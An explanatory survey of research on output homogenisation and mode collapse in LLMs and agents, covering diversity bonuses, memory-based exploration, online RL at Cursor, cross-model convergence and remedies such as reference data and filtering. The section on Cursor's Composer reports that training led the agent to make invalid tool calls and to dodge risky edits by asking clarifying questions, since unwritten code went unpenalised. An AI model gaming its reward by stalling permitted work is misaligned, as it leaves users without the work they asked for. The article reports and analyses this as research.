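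Reusing successful runs can also remove good alternatives. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GiGPO to do household chores in ALFWorld, a simulation in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. They gave it the instruction "put a spraybottle in cabinet" eight times. It succeeded every time, but in seven runs it took the same six actions, looking first on the countertop and then on the dresser, where it found a bottle. In the other run, it found one by the toilet. Going straight to the toilet would have taken five actions, so the agent had settled on a reliable route that wasn't the shortest.

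To encourage variety, the researchers added a bonus for runs that differ from others on the same task. A developer chooses what should vary, such as the places the agent visits, and the software describes each run by the share of visits the agent made to each place. The seven identical runs divided their visits equally among the countertop, dresser and cabinet, and the eighth among the countertop, toilet and cabinet. The distance between these two descriptions is √((1/3)² + (1/3)²), or 0.47. The eighth run is 0.47 from each of the others, while each common run is on average only 0.07 from the others, because six of those seven are identical to it.

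The bonus has to differ between runs, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and would cancel out a bonus that all eight runs shared for the group's variety. Fu and colleagues rescale the average distances to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiply them by a weight λ and add them to each run's advantage. With λ at 0.3, the unusual run gains about 0.8 and each common run loses about 0.1. All eight runs succeeded, so their ordinary run-level advantage would be zero and only the bonus would favour the rarer route.

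After training with this bonus, the agent went straight to the toilet in three of eight runs, checked the countertop before the toilet in four and used the dresser in one. All eight runs succeeded. Across 128 tasks with eight runs each, the average distance between successful runs rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.5%. Two settings that discourage a model from repeating words barely changed the distance.

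The effect on success depended on which kind of variety the developers rewarded and how they measured it. When they used the same distance measure to reward a varied mix of actions, such as opening or inspecting things, success fell to 86.8%. With a measure that rewards a group of runs for covering more kinds of behaviour, success stayed at 91.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

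Knowing a second solution should matter most when the usual one is unavailable. Fu and colleagues tested this with a model trained with λ at 0.5, on 15 tasks that each had two verified solutions. They either told the agent to avoid certain locations or blocked those locations without warning.

| Condition | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
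| Agent told to avoid some locations | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Locations blocked without warning | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The loss on ordinary tasks is two runs out of 120, while the gains are 20 and 18 runs out of 240. This is good evidence that the additional routes were useful. But the researchers chose tasks where an alternative existed, so the benefit would be smaller for an agent whose tasks mostly have one solution.

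Failed runs also receive the bonus. On a task where only one run in eight succeeds, a failed run's advantage is about −0.4 before the bonus, so the bonus could make an unusual failure's total advantage positive before GiGPO's step-level comparison is added. Giving the bonus only to successful runs would avoid this.

### The same narrowing without training

Agents that learn only through memory can also settle on one route. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploration collapse. The paper compares an agent without memory to Reflexion, a system in which the agent writes a reflection after each attempt and reads it before the next. Both used Gemini 3 Flash.

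In a maze of 25 rooms, each agent had 20 attempts of ten steps each. Reflexion found a route to a reward of 40 and kept repeating it, but never found the room worth 80. The agent without memory sometimes found it, although its average score was lower. In most of the comparisons on three text adventure games, Reflexion again had a higher average score but a lower maximum than the agent without memory.

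A more erratic agent gets a higher best score from the same number of attempts, so the higher maximum does not mean that the agent without memory was more capable. That agent also cannot remember its best run and repeat it. The comparison matters because Reflexion could have learned from a run that good if it had ever produced one.

APEX, Li and colleagues' system, keeps a map of milestones, such as picking up a lantern, and records which ones must be reached before others. For each milestone, it stores the number of attempts and the average and variance of the reward. It then draws a random value for each available milestone from a bell curve centred on its average reward, and pursues the milestone with the highest value. The curve is wider for milestones with few attempts or variable rewards, so APEX still chooses them sometimes. Untried milestones always take priority. Every few attempts,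 a language model also reads summaries of recent runs and adds options that the agent saw but never pursued.

On nine text adventure games, APEX had a higher average score over the last five of 50 attempts than any of the five systems it was compared with. Its lead was large on Deephome (103.4 against 56.8 for the next best) and small on Detective (322 against 314). On WebArena, it succeeded on 68% of tasks on a Reddit-like forum, compared with 54% for the next best, but on map tasks it was only about one point ahead of an agent with no memory. When the researchers stopped adding untried options to APEX's map, its score fell from 46 to 24 on the game Pentari and from 29 to 5 on Ztuu.

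APEX normally credits a milestone only with its own reward and the rewards of later milestones that depended on it. In one test, Li and colleagues instead credited each milestone with all the rewards that came after it, much as a success label credits a whole run.

| Game | Credit for everything that followed | Credit only for what the milestone made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
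| Pentari | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| Ztuu | 17.0 | 29.0 |

The difference on Zork1 is too small to mean much, because the study reports both 73.0 and 70.2 for what appears to be the same setting. On the other two games, crediting irrelevant steps seems to have led the agent to worse choices. Both remedies in APEX rely on a language model to identify milestones and untried options, so the agent would not discover a route that left no sign in earlier runs.

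### Training on what users accept

The experiments above used test environments, but some developers also train deployed products on users' reactions. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published two accounts of doing so. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes the model behind Tab, a feature that suggests the user's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

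In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This is negative when *p* is below 25%, so the model then gets a higher expected reward by making no suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is also a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the dropped suggestions appear to be ones they would have rejected. The model could still have dropped useful suggestions in, say, a less common programming language without much effect on the totals. Such a loss would not show up in the log, which covers only the suggestions that users saw.

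Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reimplementation of this kind of training. The reimplementation records a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A complicated suggestion is therefore recorded as rejected if the programmer takes longer than that to check it. Cursor may use different rules.

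Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version every five hours. Each version must first pass automated tests. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures probably overlap with the reward, so they are weaker evidence of quality than an independent test would be.

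Jackson and colleagues also disclose two habits that training amplified by mistake. One was making invalid tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands when they are valid. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, training made its ordinary attempts less likely but never penalised invalid calls. Composer began to make them on such tasks, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

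The other habit was putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits rather than penalise every question, because asking is often the right thing to do.

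Cursor found the falling edit rate because it was already monitoring it. Neither account reports how varied the suggestions or edits were, or whether the agent came to solve similar problems in fewer ways. Each release also changes the code that users keep and build on, and that code becomes part of the next version's input.

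## Whether different models and their users are becoming alike

If one company's agent solves every problem the same way, its users can switch to a rival's, but that would not help if the rivals' agents all took the same approach. Researchers have looked for this kind of similarity between language models and between the people who use them.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence on models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used GPT-4o to find requests with more than one good answer in WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations. It found 26,070 of these open-ended queries, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per query from each model.

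The researchers compared responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the model's own responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. By comparison, randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

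Some responses overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to advertise a phone case. In the study's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the responses formed a large group describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

### Why the comparison matters

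Two answers to the same query share a subject and usually a similar length and tone, so their embeddings will be closer than those of answers to different queries, even if the two have no idea in common. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore less striking than it looks next to 0.1, because the lower figure compares answers to different queries, such as a metaphor about time and an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

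*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a stricter comparison, taking responses that answered the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model read the text. The responses came from 43 of the models in the original study.

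| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (embedding clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

A pair above 0.8 can therefore contain two distinct ideas. But the original study reported that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. This is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but it appears to come from a chart of average similarities per query, which would make it hard to compare with the 20% and 32%.

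Under the stricter comparison, two models with an average similarity of 0.71 are about as close as two different ideas, while two at 0.82 are clearly closer. However, the different ideas all came from language models. Any writing style the models share would make these pairs more similar too, so the comparison may hide some of the convergence.

Comparing the models with people would help, because people have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked people to respond to three prompts in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses and did not use the results.

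They also dispute that the time metaphors form two clusters. When a language model labelled what each response compared time to, a river appeared in 90% of the original responses and weaving in only 3%. In a new sample of 750 responses from 15 models, a river appeared in 80.5%, followed by a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and many rarer images.

This corrects the description but does not show that the responses were varied. Much of the long tail came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among responses in the new sample that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so this example makes the models look narrower than they are in general.

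### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered each prompt eight times in a single word, so he could check whether two answers matched without using embeddings.

For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of all responses. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak was just as dominant when the models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit did not create the strongest preferences.

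When models did not give the most common answer, they often gave the same second choice. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Consulting several companies' models may therefore give little more variety than asking one model several times.

For the census, Parikh also compared the models' answers in 20 categories with the first answers American students gave when listing examples of those categories in an older psychology study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For instance, only 31% of students named oak as their first tree.

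Each person gave one first answer, while each model gave eight, so pooling the models' answers could distort the comparison. Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full human data. The top choice then had 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's.

The students were also a narrow group, as shown by the 66% who named the United States when asked for a country. The models named it only twice in 820 answers and chose Japan, France or Canada more often. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers. But naming a tree is a much smaller task than writing a story, and a familiar example may be what the user wants.

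### Models that vary more than people

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses a collision ratio to compare the variety of models' answers with that of people's answers. The ratio is the probability that two of a model's answers match divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model's answers match twice as often as people's do.

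On three opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth model's was closer to 1. For programming problems, the researchers compared the programs' structure because two programs rarely match exactly. The typical ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models were more alike than people's, while those from both Qwen models were more varied.

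The extra variety may consist partly of errors. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Comparing only correct programs would show whether the Qwen models also produced a wider variety of working solutions.

Variety also depends on the prompt. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave models a different author biography for each story. For stories modelled on prize-nominated novels, this lowered the average similarity from 0.68 to 0.58. Across the genres studied, the AI stories were on average more varied than human ones, though they did not cover quite the same range. Most users don't supply a new biography with each story request, so this result shows what models can produce rather than what people usually receive.

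### Changes over three years

Showing that models are becoming more alike requires measuring their similarity at more than one time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend in similarity among 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the models into nine groups by release date and measured the distance between responses from different companies' models within each group.

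On a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of an object such as a shoe, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the queries from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The larger fall is based on ten objects. The researchers also embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so the distance could fall if newer models write lists with more similar lengths and layouts, even if their ideas stay equally varied.

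In the census, later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more common answers than their predecessors, while several recent Claude models gave less common ones. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no reliable trend across the six main companies. Together, the two studies are evidence of some convergence in particular tasks and model families, but not of all models moving steadily towards the same answers.

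### People who use the same assistant

Experiments with writers suggest that when models produce similar outputs, their users' writing can become more similar too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews three of these experiments. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-assisted stories were better but more alike. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less varied across authors when people wrote with an instruction-tuned model. Anderson and colleagues found a similar loss of variety across people who brainstormed with ChatGPT.

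Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with another creativity support tool. The ChatGPT users produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas differed less from one person to the next. Using a tool therefore does not by itself explain the loss of variety.

A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 31% of people name an oak when asked for a tree, as in the student survey, and a model names it 95% of the time. If half of people copy the model's answer and the rest answer for themselves, oak's share rises to 63%. Real writers can reject or rework a suggestion, so the effect would usually be smaller.

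More assistants might help if they offer different ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that assistants with specialised roles could expose writers to more possibilities than a single general one, but could also distract them. Judging by the census, another company's general assistant may add few new ideas.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of these experiments leave a person in charge of the task while the AI offers suggestions. The results may not apply when a model does most of the writing and a person contributes at only one stage. The experiments also do not retrain the model on what people wrote, so they measure the effect of using an assistant but not whether that effect grows over repeated rounds of training.

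### How model language could return to training data

According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 published texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex while leaving its core content the same.

Such a change could occur because people publish text that a model wrote or edited, or because they have picked up the model's vocabulary themselves. Word counts in published text cannot distinguish between these explanations. Showing that people have adopted the vocabulary would require samples of their unassisted writing or speech, ideally from before and after they began using a model.

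Either route can return model language to future training data, but the long-run results could differ. In the oak example, training raised oak's share from 31% among humans to 95% in the model, multiplying its odds by about 42. Suppose each new model learns from the latest mixture of human and model text, and training multiplies the odds by 42 each time. If half of people always answer for themselves, oak's share of the text rises from 63% to about 65% and then stops, because the unassisted half acts as reference data.

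If those people instead gradually adopted the share of oaks they read about, this limit would disappear and oak's share would keep rising towards 100%. Similarly, in the theory of recommender loops, changing tastes can let an early lead grow. The oak example assumes that training favours oak equally strongly in every round, which nobody has shown for real models.

Parikh argues that people who write with models already close the feedback loop by publishing the answers those models give most often. This is plausible, but his census does not measure how much of this text enters training data or whether it changes the next model.

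Text can also pass through models several times before anyone trains on it. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence 50 times in succession. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they soon repeated themselves, with one alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, they produced many more versions. Repeated rephrasing can therefore narrow or widen the range of wording, depending on how the model chooses tokens.

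### Rival causes of similarity between models

Even without a feedback loop, models could resemble one another because they learned from the same web text, the same teacher models or similar rewards. Comparing models at different stages of training helps separate these causes, because web text affects the base model, teachers' examples usually enter during SFT, and rewards act mainly during DPO and RL.

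Parikh gave his prompts to three openly documented series of models at each stage. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest rise came with SFT, but part of it may reflect models learning to answer at all, since a base model only continues text. To check this, Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, so much of the shared preference was present before SFT.

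### What shared web text explains

A model that copied word frequencies would not produce this pattern. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", yet only four of 828 vegetable answers were "potato". Parikh calculates that if responses were drawn from the models' answers in proportion to word frequency, the usual favourite would make up 12% of them on average, rather than the observed 63%. The favourites could still come from web text less directly, for example through lists of typical vegetables.

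In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much supervised fine-tuning data contributes to convergence. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they would test. The model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics. Adding one example with the favourite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, while adding one with an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect.

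Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results limit this claim, because the model learned an unlikely metaphor from just five to seven copies. Real SFT datasets contain millions of examples and can repeat an idea far more often.

Models that learn from different texts can also organise meaning in similar ways, without a common teacher or even a common language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares five models that different groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Their internal representations of matching sentences had similarities of 0.61 to 0.84 on a scale up to 1, compared with about 0.18 for sentences that did not match. This similarity does not show that the models would choose the same tree or metaphor.

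### What teachers and rewards add

The word "serendipity" may be an example of a teacher's influence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common output, at 14%. It appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In the tool-use examples, a simulated random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. Parikh treats the link as a correlation because he did not remove those examples and retrain the model.

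Models trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up more than its common word choices. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero and Gu, 2025) found that models readily reproduce their post-training data. Two companies that train on the same teacher's outputs may therefore be training indirectly on that teacher's post-training data.

Shared rare answers are better evidence of a common source than shared popular ones, just as two pupils who make the same strange mistake are more likely to have copied than two who give the same correct answer. In the census, models from the same family shared specific rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. But models in a family can share web text, teacher models and rewards, and the result does not show which of these is the cause. The test could not reliably link any individual pair of models, partly because 96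 prompts produce few rare answers.

Similar rewards are another possible cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that scoring models' ratings matched people's less closely when the responses were of similar quality. If different companies' scoring models give the highest score to the same one of several equally good answers, RL could push their language models towards it. However, DPO and RL changed the shares in the table much less than SFT did, and they moved Tülu slightly away from the common answers. Rewards could still have an indirect effect if the teacher models that generated the SFT examples had gone through RL.

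Shared web text also does not determine how similar models' answers end up. DeepSeek V3.2 and an earlier version, V3-0324, come from the same base model, but V3.2 was trained further. In the census, a typical answer from V3-0324 matched about 33% of other models' responses, while a typical answer from V3.2 matched about 11%. Much of the difference arose because V3.2 sampled more widely, and it narrowed when both models gave their most probable answers.

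A repeated loop could strengthen any of these causes, but a rise in similarity from one release to the next would not prove that it had, because companies may also be adopting more similar training methods. A direct test would train two groups of copies of the same base model for several rounds, one group on the outputs of earlier models and the other only on text written by people. If both groups had the same amount of data and the same rewards, the difference in similarity between them would show how much the loop contributed.

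## Keeping the training data varied

In the oak example, the share of oaks stopped rising because half of the people always answered for themselves, and their answers went into every new dataset. Developers can get the same effect deliberately by adding reference data, meaning data from outside the loop, usually produced by people. They can also change how they select, filter or label the traces they reuse.

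### Adding reference data in every round

With no outside data, watercolours eventually drive out photographs if users prefer them by three to one. Ferbach and colleagues also analyse a loop in which reference data makes up a fixed fraction *s* of the training data in every round. The next model's shares are then

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *s* × *p*_ref(*x*) + (1 − *s*) × *p*ₜ(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

where *p*_ref(*x*) is an output's share of the reference data and *H*(*x*) is the same growth factor from user choice as before.

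Suppose the model and the reference data both start with half watercolours and half photographs, and users choose among very many images. If e^*r* is 3 for watercolours and 1 for photographs, 75% of the images users pick in the first round are watercolours. If half of the training data is reference data, the next model produces 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5% watercolours. The share then rises to 66.7%, then 67.9%, and settles at 68.3%. The table gives the final results for other amounts of reference data. Average appeal is the average of e^*r*, which starts at 2.

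| Reference data | Watercolours | Photographs | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 10% | 93% | 7% | 2.85 |
| 20% | 86% | 14% | 2.72 |
| 50% | 68% | 32% | 2.37 |
| 80% | 56% | 44% | 2.12 |

Users still get more of what they like, but the gain shrinks as the amount of reference data grows. Ferbach and colleagues prove that there is always some gain if the loop starts from the reference distribution and users like some outputs more than others. The average of e^*r* exceeds its value in the reference data by at least

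*s*²(1 − *s*) × (*K* − 1)/*K* × variance of e^*r* ÷ e^*r*\*

where the variance is that of the reference data. This guarantee is loose. With 50% reference data, it promises a gain of 0.04 in the example, while the actual gain is 0.37.

They also prove that if the share of reference data in training, *s*, is greater than 1 − 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of outputs users choose among, the model's KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds log(*s*/(1 − *K*(1 − *s*))). When users choose among four images, the limit applies only if more than 75% of the training data is reference data. At 80%, the limit is log 4.

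That limit alone would not protect variety, because a model could drop three quarters of the reference outputs and still be within log 4 of the reference data. The first term of the update protects variety better, because every output keeps at least *s* times its share of the reference data, however unpopular it is. With only 10% reference data, a behaviour that makes up 1% of that data keeps a share of at least 0.1%. It can still be missing from one round's training data by chance, but fresh reference data can bring it back in the next. The term does not protect behaviours missing from the reference data.

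### How much reference data is enough

In practice, the loop may need less reference data than the distance theorem requires. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on two thirds real images and one third selected outputs, with a classifier's confidence as the reward. The ten image classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. In each round, the researchers selected 2,500 of 50,000 images, or one in twenty. If each selection was a choice among twenty images, the theorem would have required more than 95% real images.

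The requirement is stricter when users' tastes move towards what they see. Wei and colleagues prove that such a loop has a single stable outcome, whatever its starting point, if

(1 − *s*) × (*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1

Here *L*ₚ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly a change in the current model's outputs can affect the next model's, and *L*_w = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in tastes. The number τ sets how strongly users' choices depend on reward. As τ approaches zero, *L*ₚ approaches 6 and *L*_w approaches 0, so the condition requires more than 83% reference data even when users choose almost at random. At τ = 1, it requires over 99.7%. At τ = 5, the value used in the main experiment, it allows fewer than one training example in ten billion to come from the loop.

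These figures come from a worst-case proof, and the amount needed in practice can be lower. In the earlier example of aeroplanes and cats, τ was also 5. There, the model settles at 50/50 as long as reference data split evenly between the two makes up more than five sevenths (about 71%) of the training data. With less, the image that takes an early lead stays ahead. At 50% reference data, it ends up at about 73%.

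Wei and colleagues tested a mixture with 90% real images. The classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. This is only weak evidence for a single stable outcome, because the real images in both runs came from the same balanced dataset.

Such amounts are more realistic at some stages of training than at others. Pre-training can draw on a large stock of human text, but RL has no reference data unless developers add some. An image service that wanted 75% reference data would need three outside images for every image its users selected. There may be few human examples to add for an agent that uses a company's own refund software.

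### Choosing which reference data to buy

Some reference data also costs more than the rest, so Wei and colleagues developed a method for finding the cheapest mixture that keeps chosen categories above a minimum share. For example, if trucks must make up at least 8% of outputs, their share of the reference data multiplied by *s* must be at least 8%. The method uses linear programming to find the cheapest mixture that meets all such conditions for each of several values of *s*, then picks the cheapest of these mixtures.

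In a test with ten image classes, the researchers required at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Images of these classes had a simulated cost of 25 to 30 each, compared with 1 for an aeroplane or a car. Users initially preferred aeroplanes.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share of a protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each class | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
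| Equal numbers of each class | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The method and a balanced mixture both met the target, but the method cost a third less because it left out almost everything except the four protected classes. At these costs, the cheapest solution devotes about 97% of the reference data to those four classes and the rest to aeroplanes or cars. It includes no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so the reference data does nothing to stop those classes from disappearing. Developers who use this method need to know in advance what they want to keep.

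### Selecting with more than one reward

Disagreement between users can also preserve variety. In the earlier example of sabotage, watercolours settled at 70% when 40% of users had the opposite preference. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study the same kind of loop, but treat both preferences as genuine. Each selection uses reward *r*₁ with probability *q* and reward *r*₂ otherwise. With very many options, the update is

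*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × [*q* × e^*r*₁(*x*)/*Z*₁ + (1 − *q*) × e^*r*₂(*x*)/*Z*₂]

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the averages of e^*r*₁ and e^*r*₂ over the current model's outputs.

Suppose 60% of selections come from people who prefer watercolours to photographs by *k* to one, and the other 40% come from people who prefer photographs by the same ratio. If *q* is the first group's share of selections (here 0.6), the share of watercolours stops changing when it reaches (*q*(*k* + 1) − 1)/(*k* − 1).

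| Strength of each preference | Final share of watercolours |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 to 1 | 70% |
| 10 to 1 | 62% |
| 100 to 1 | 60% |

The stronger the preferences, the closer the final shares come to the sizes of the two groups. With weak preferences, each group often picks the other's favourite, which helps whichever favourite is already more common. Falahati and colleagues call this effect leakage, and prove that both favourites survive if each group makes a large enough share of the selections compared with the leakage. In this example, photographs disappear if the preferences are 1.5 to 1 or weaker. For preferences of three to one, the proven condition requires each group to make more than a third of the selections, while the exact threshold in this example is a quarter.

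The developers must keep the two groups' rewards separate. If they instead select outputs by a weighted average of the rewards, with weights of 60% and 40%, watercolours always score higher and replace everything else.

Even with separate rewards, an output that everyone likes fairly well can disappear. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and e^*r* is 3 for a group's own favourite, 1 for the other group's favourite and 1.8 for ink drawings in both groups. When watercolours and photographs each make up about half of the images, the average of e^*r* is 2 in both groups, so the share of ink drawings falls by about 10% in each round. If the value for ink drawings were 2.5 instead, they would eventually replace both favourites.

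Falahati and colleagues prove that outputs near neither group's favourite disappear at a geometric rate, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that such outputs always have a growth factor below one. They also describe the final mixture as a fair bargain between the groups, but their proof compares only mixtures of the two favourites and leaves out compromises that both groups might accept, such as ink drawings.

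They tested the approach by repeatedly retraining an image generator on ten classes of image, using rewards that each favoured one class. The table expresses their entropy figures as the equivalent number of equally common classes.

| Rewards used for selection | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 |
| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 2.2 |
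| Two, used equally | 3.0 |
| Three, used equally | 3.9 |
| Five, used equally | 5.4 |

More rewards preserved more classes, but even five rewards preserved only about half of the original variety. The 30/70 result is worse than the simple theory predicts, since a 30% group should keep its favourite if its preference is stronger than about 2.3 to 1. A small number of options could explain this. If users choose among three images, a rare image can at most triple its share of the selections made by people who like it. When those people make 30% of the selections, the image's growth factor is about 0.9. Weak simulated preferences or imperfect training could also be responsible.

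Falahati and colleagues also report better image quality with more rewards. But their measure compares the whole set of outputs with real images, so restoring a missing class improves the score even if no individual image looks better.

### Limiting near-duplicates

Developers can also limit how many similar traces they keep for each problem. Suppose a model writes 40 correct solutions to the pens problem, 36 in code and 4 in prose. If the code solutions fall into six groups of nearly identical texts and the prose solutions into three, keeping one from each group raises the share of prose in the training data for this problem from 10% (4 of 40) to 33% (3 of 9).

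The same rule gives more weight to unusual mistakes. Suppose two more solutions reach £8 through different faulty arguments. They make up 2 of the 42 solutions (5%) before the limit and 2 of 11 (18%) after it. A limit on duplicates therefore works best with a test that checks more than the final answer. The limit cannot restore a method that appears in none of the sampled solutions.

The effect of removing duplicates depends on how the software defines a duplicate. If it compares wording, it may keep two programs that use the same method but different variable names. Zhao and colleagues removed duplicates in their filtered fine-tuning run, but that run differed from their RL runs in too many other ways to show how much the removal helped.

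### Filtering out repetitive text

In large pre-training datasets, developers routinely remove near-duplicate documents. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, proposes a filter for repetition within each document instead. Starting from each word, the software finds the shortest run of words that has not appeared earlier in the document. If a story contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat sat on the rug", the second passage has a run of six words before it becomes new. For a document of *n* words, the score is

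*n* log₂ *n* ÷ the sum of these run lengths

This estimates the entropy rate, which is how much new information each word adds. A repetitive document has long runs and a low score. The calculation needs no language model and takes less than a hundredth of a second for 1,500 words.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own writing for six rounds. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents on a fixed set of topics, and a filter chose 40 for training. The table shows how outputs after the sixth round differed from those of a model trained on randomly chosen documents. The second filter keeps the documents that compress least with gzip, a common compression program, and the third keeps those where the model was most uncertain about the next word.

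| Filter | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repetition within a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Compression | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Model's uncertainty | +7% | +4% | −3% |

The differences for the third filter were not statistically significant. After one round of fine-tuning, the model was similarly uncertain about all its documents, so the filter had little basis for ranking them. A filter that counted repeated four-word sequences did not help either.

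The entropy-rate filter slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. The documents it selected at the start had an average score of 3.98. After six rounds, the outputs scored 1.43 with the filter and 0.79 without it. At this document length, these three scores correspond to average runs of about 3, 7 and 13 words. Each condition had only one training run, so the statistical tests do not cover chance differences between training runs, but Mitchell found a similar advantage with a smaller Llama model.

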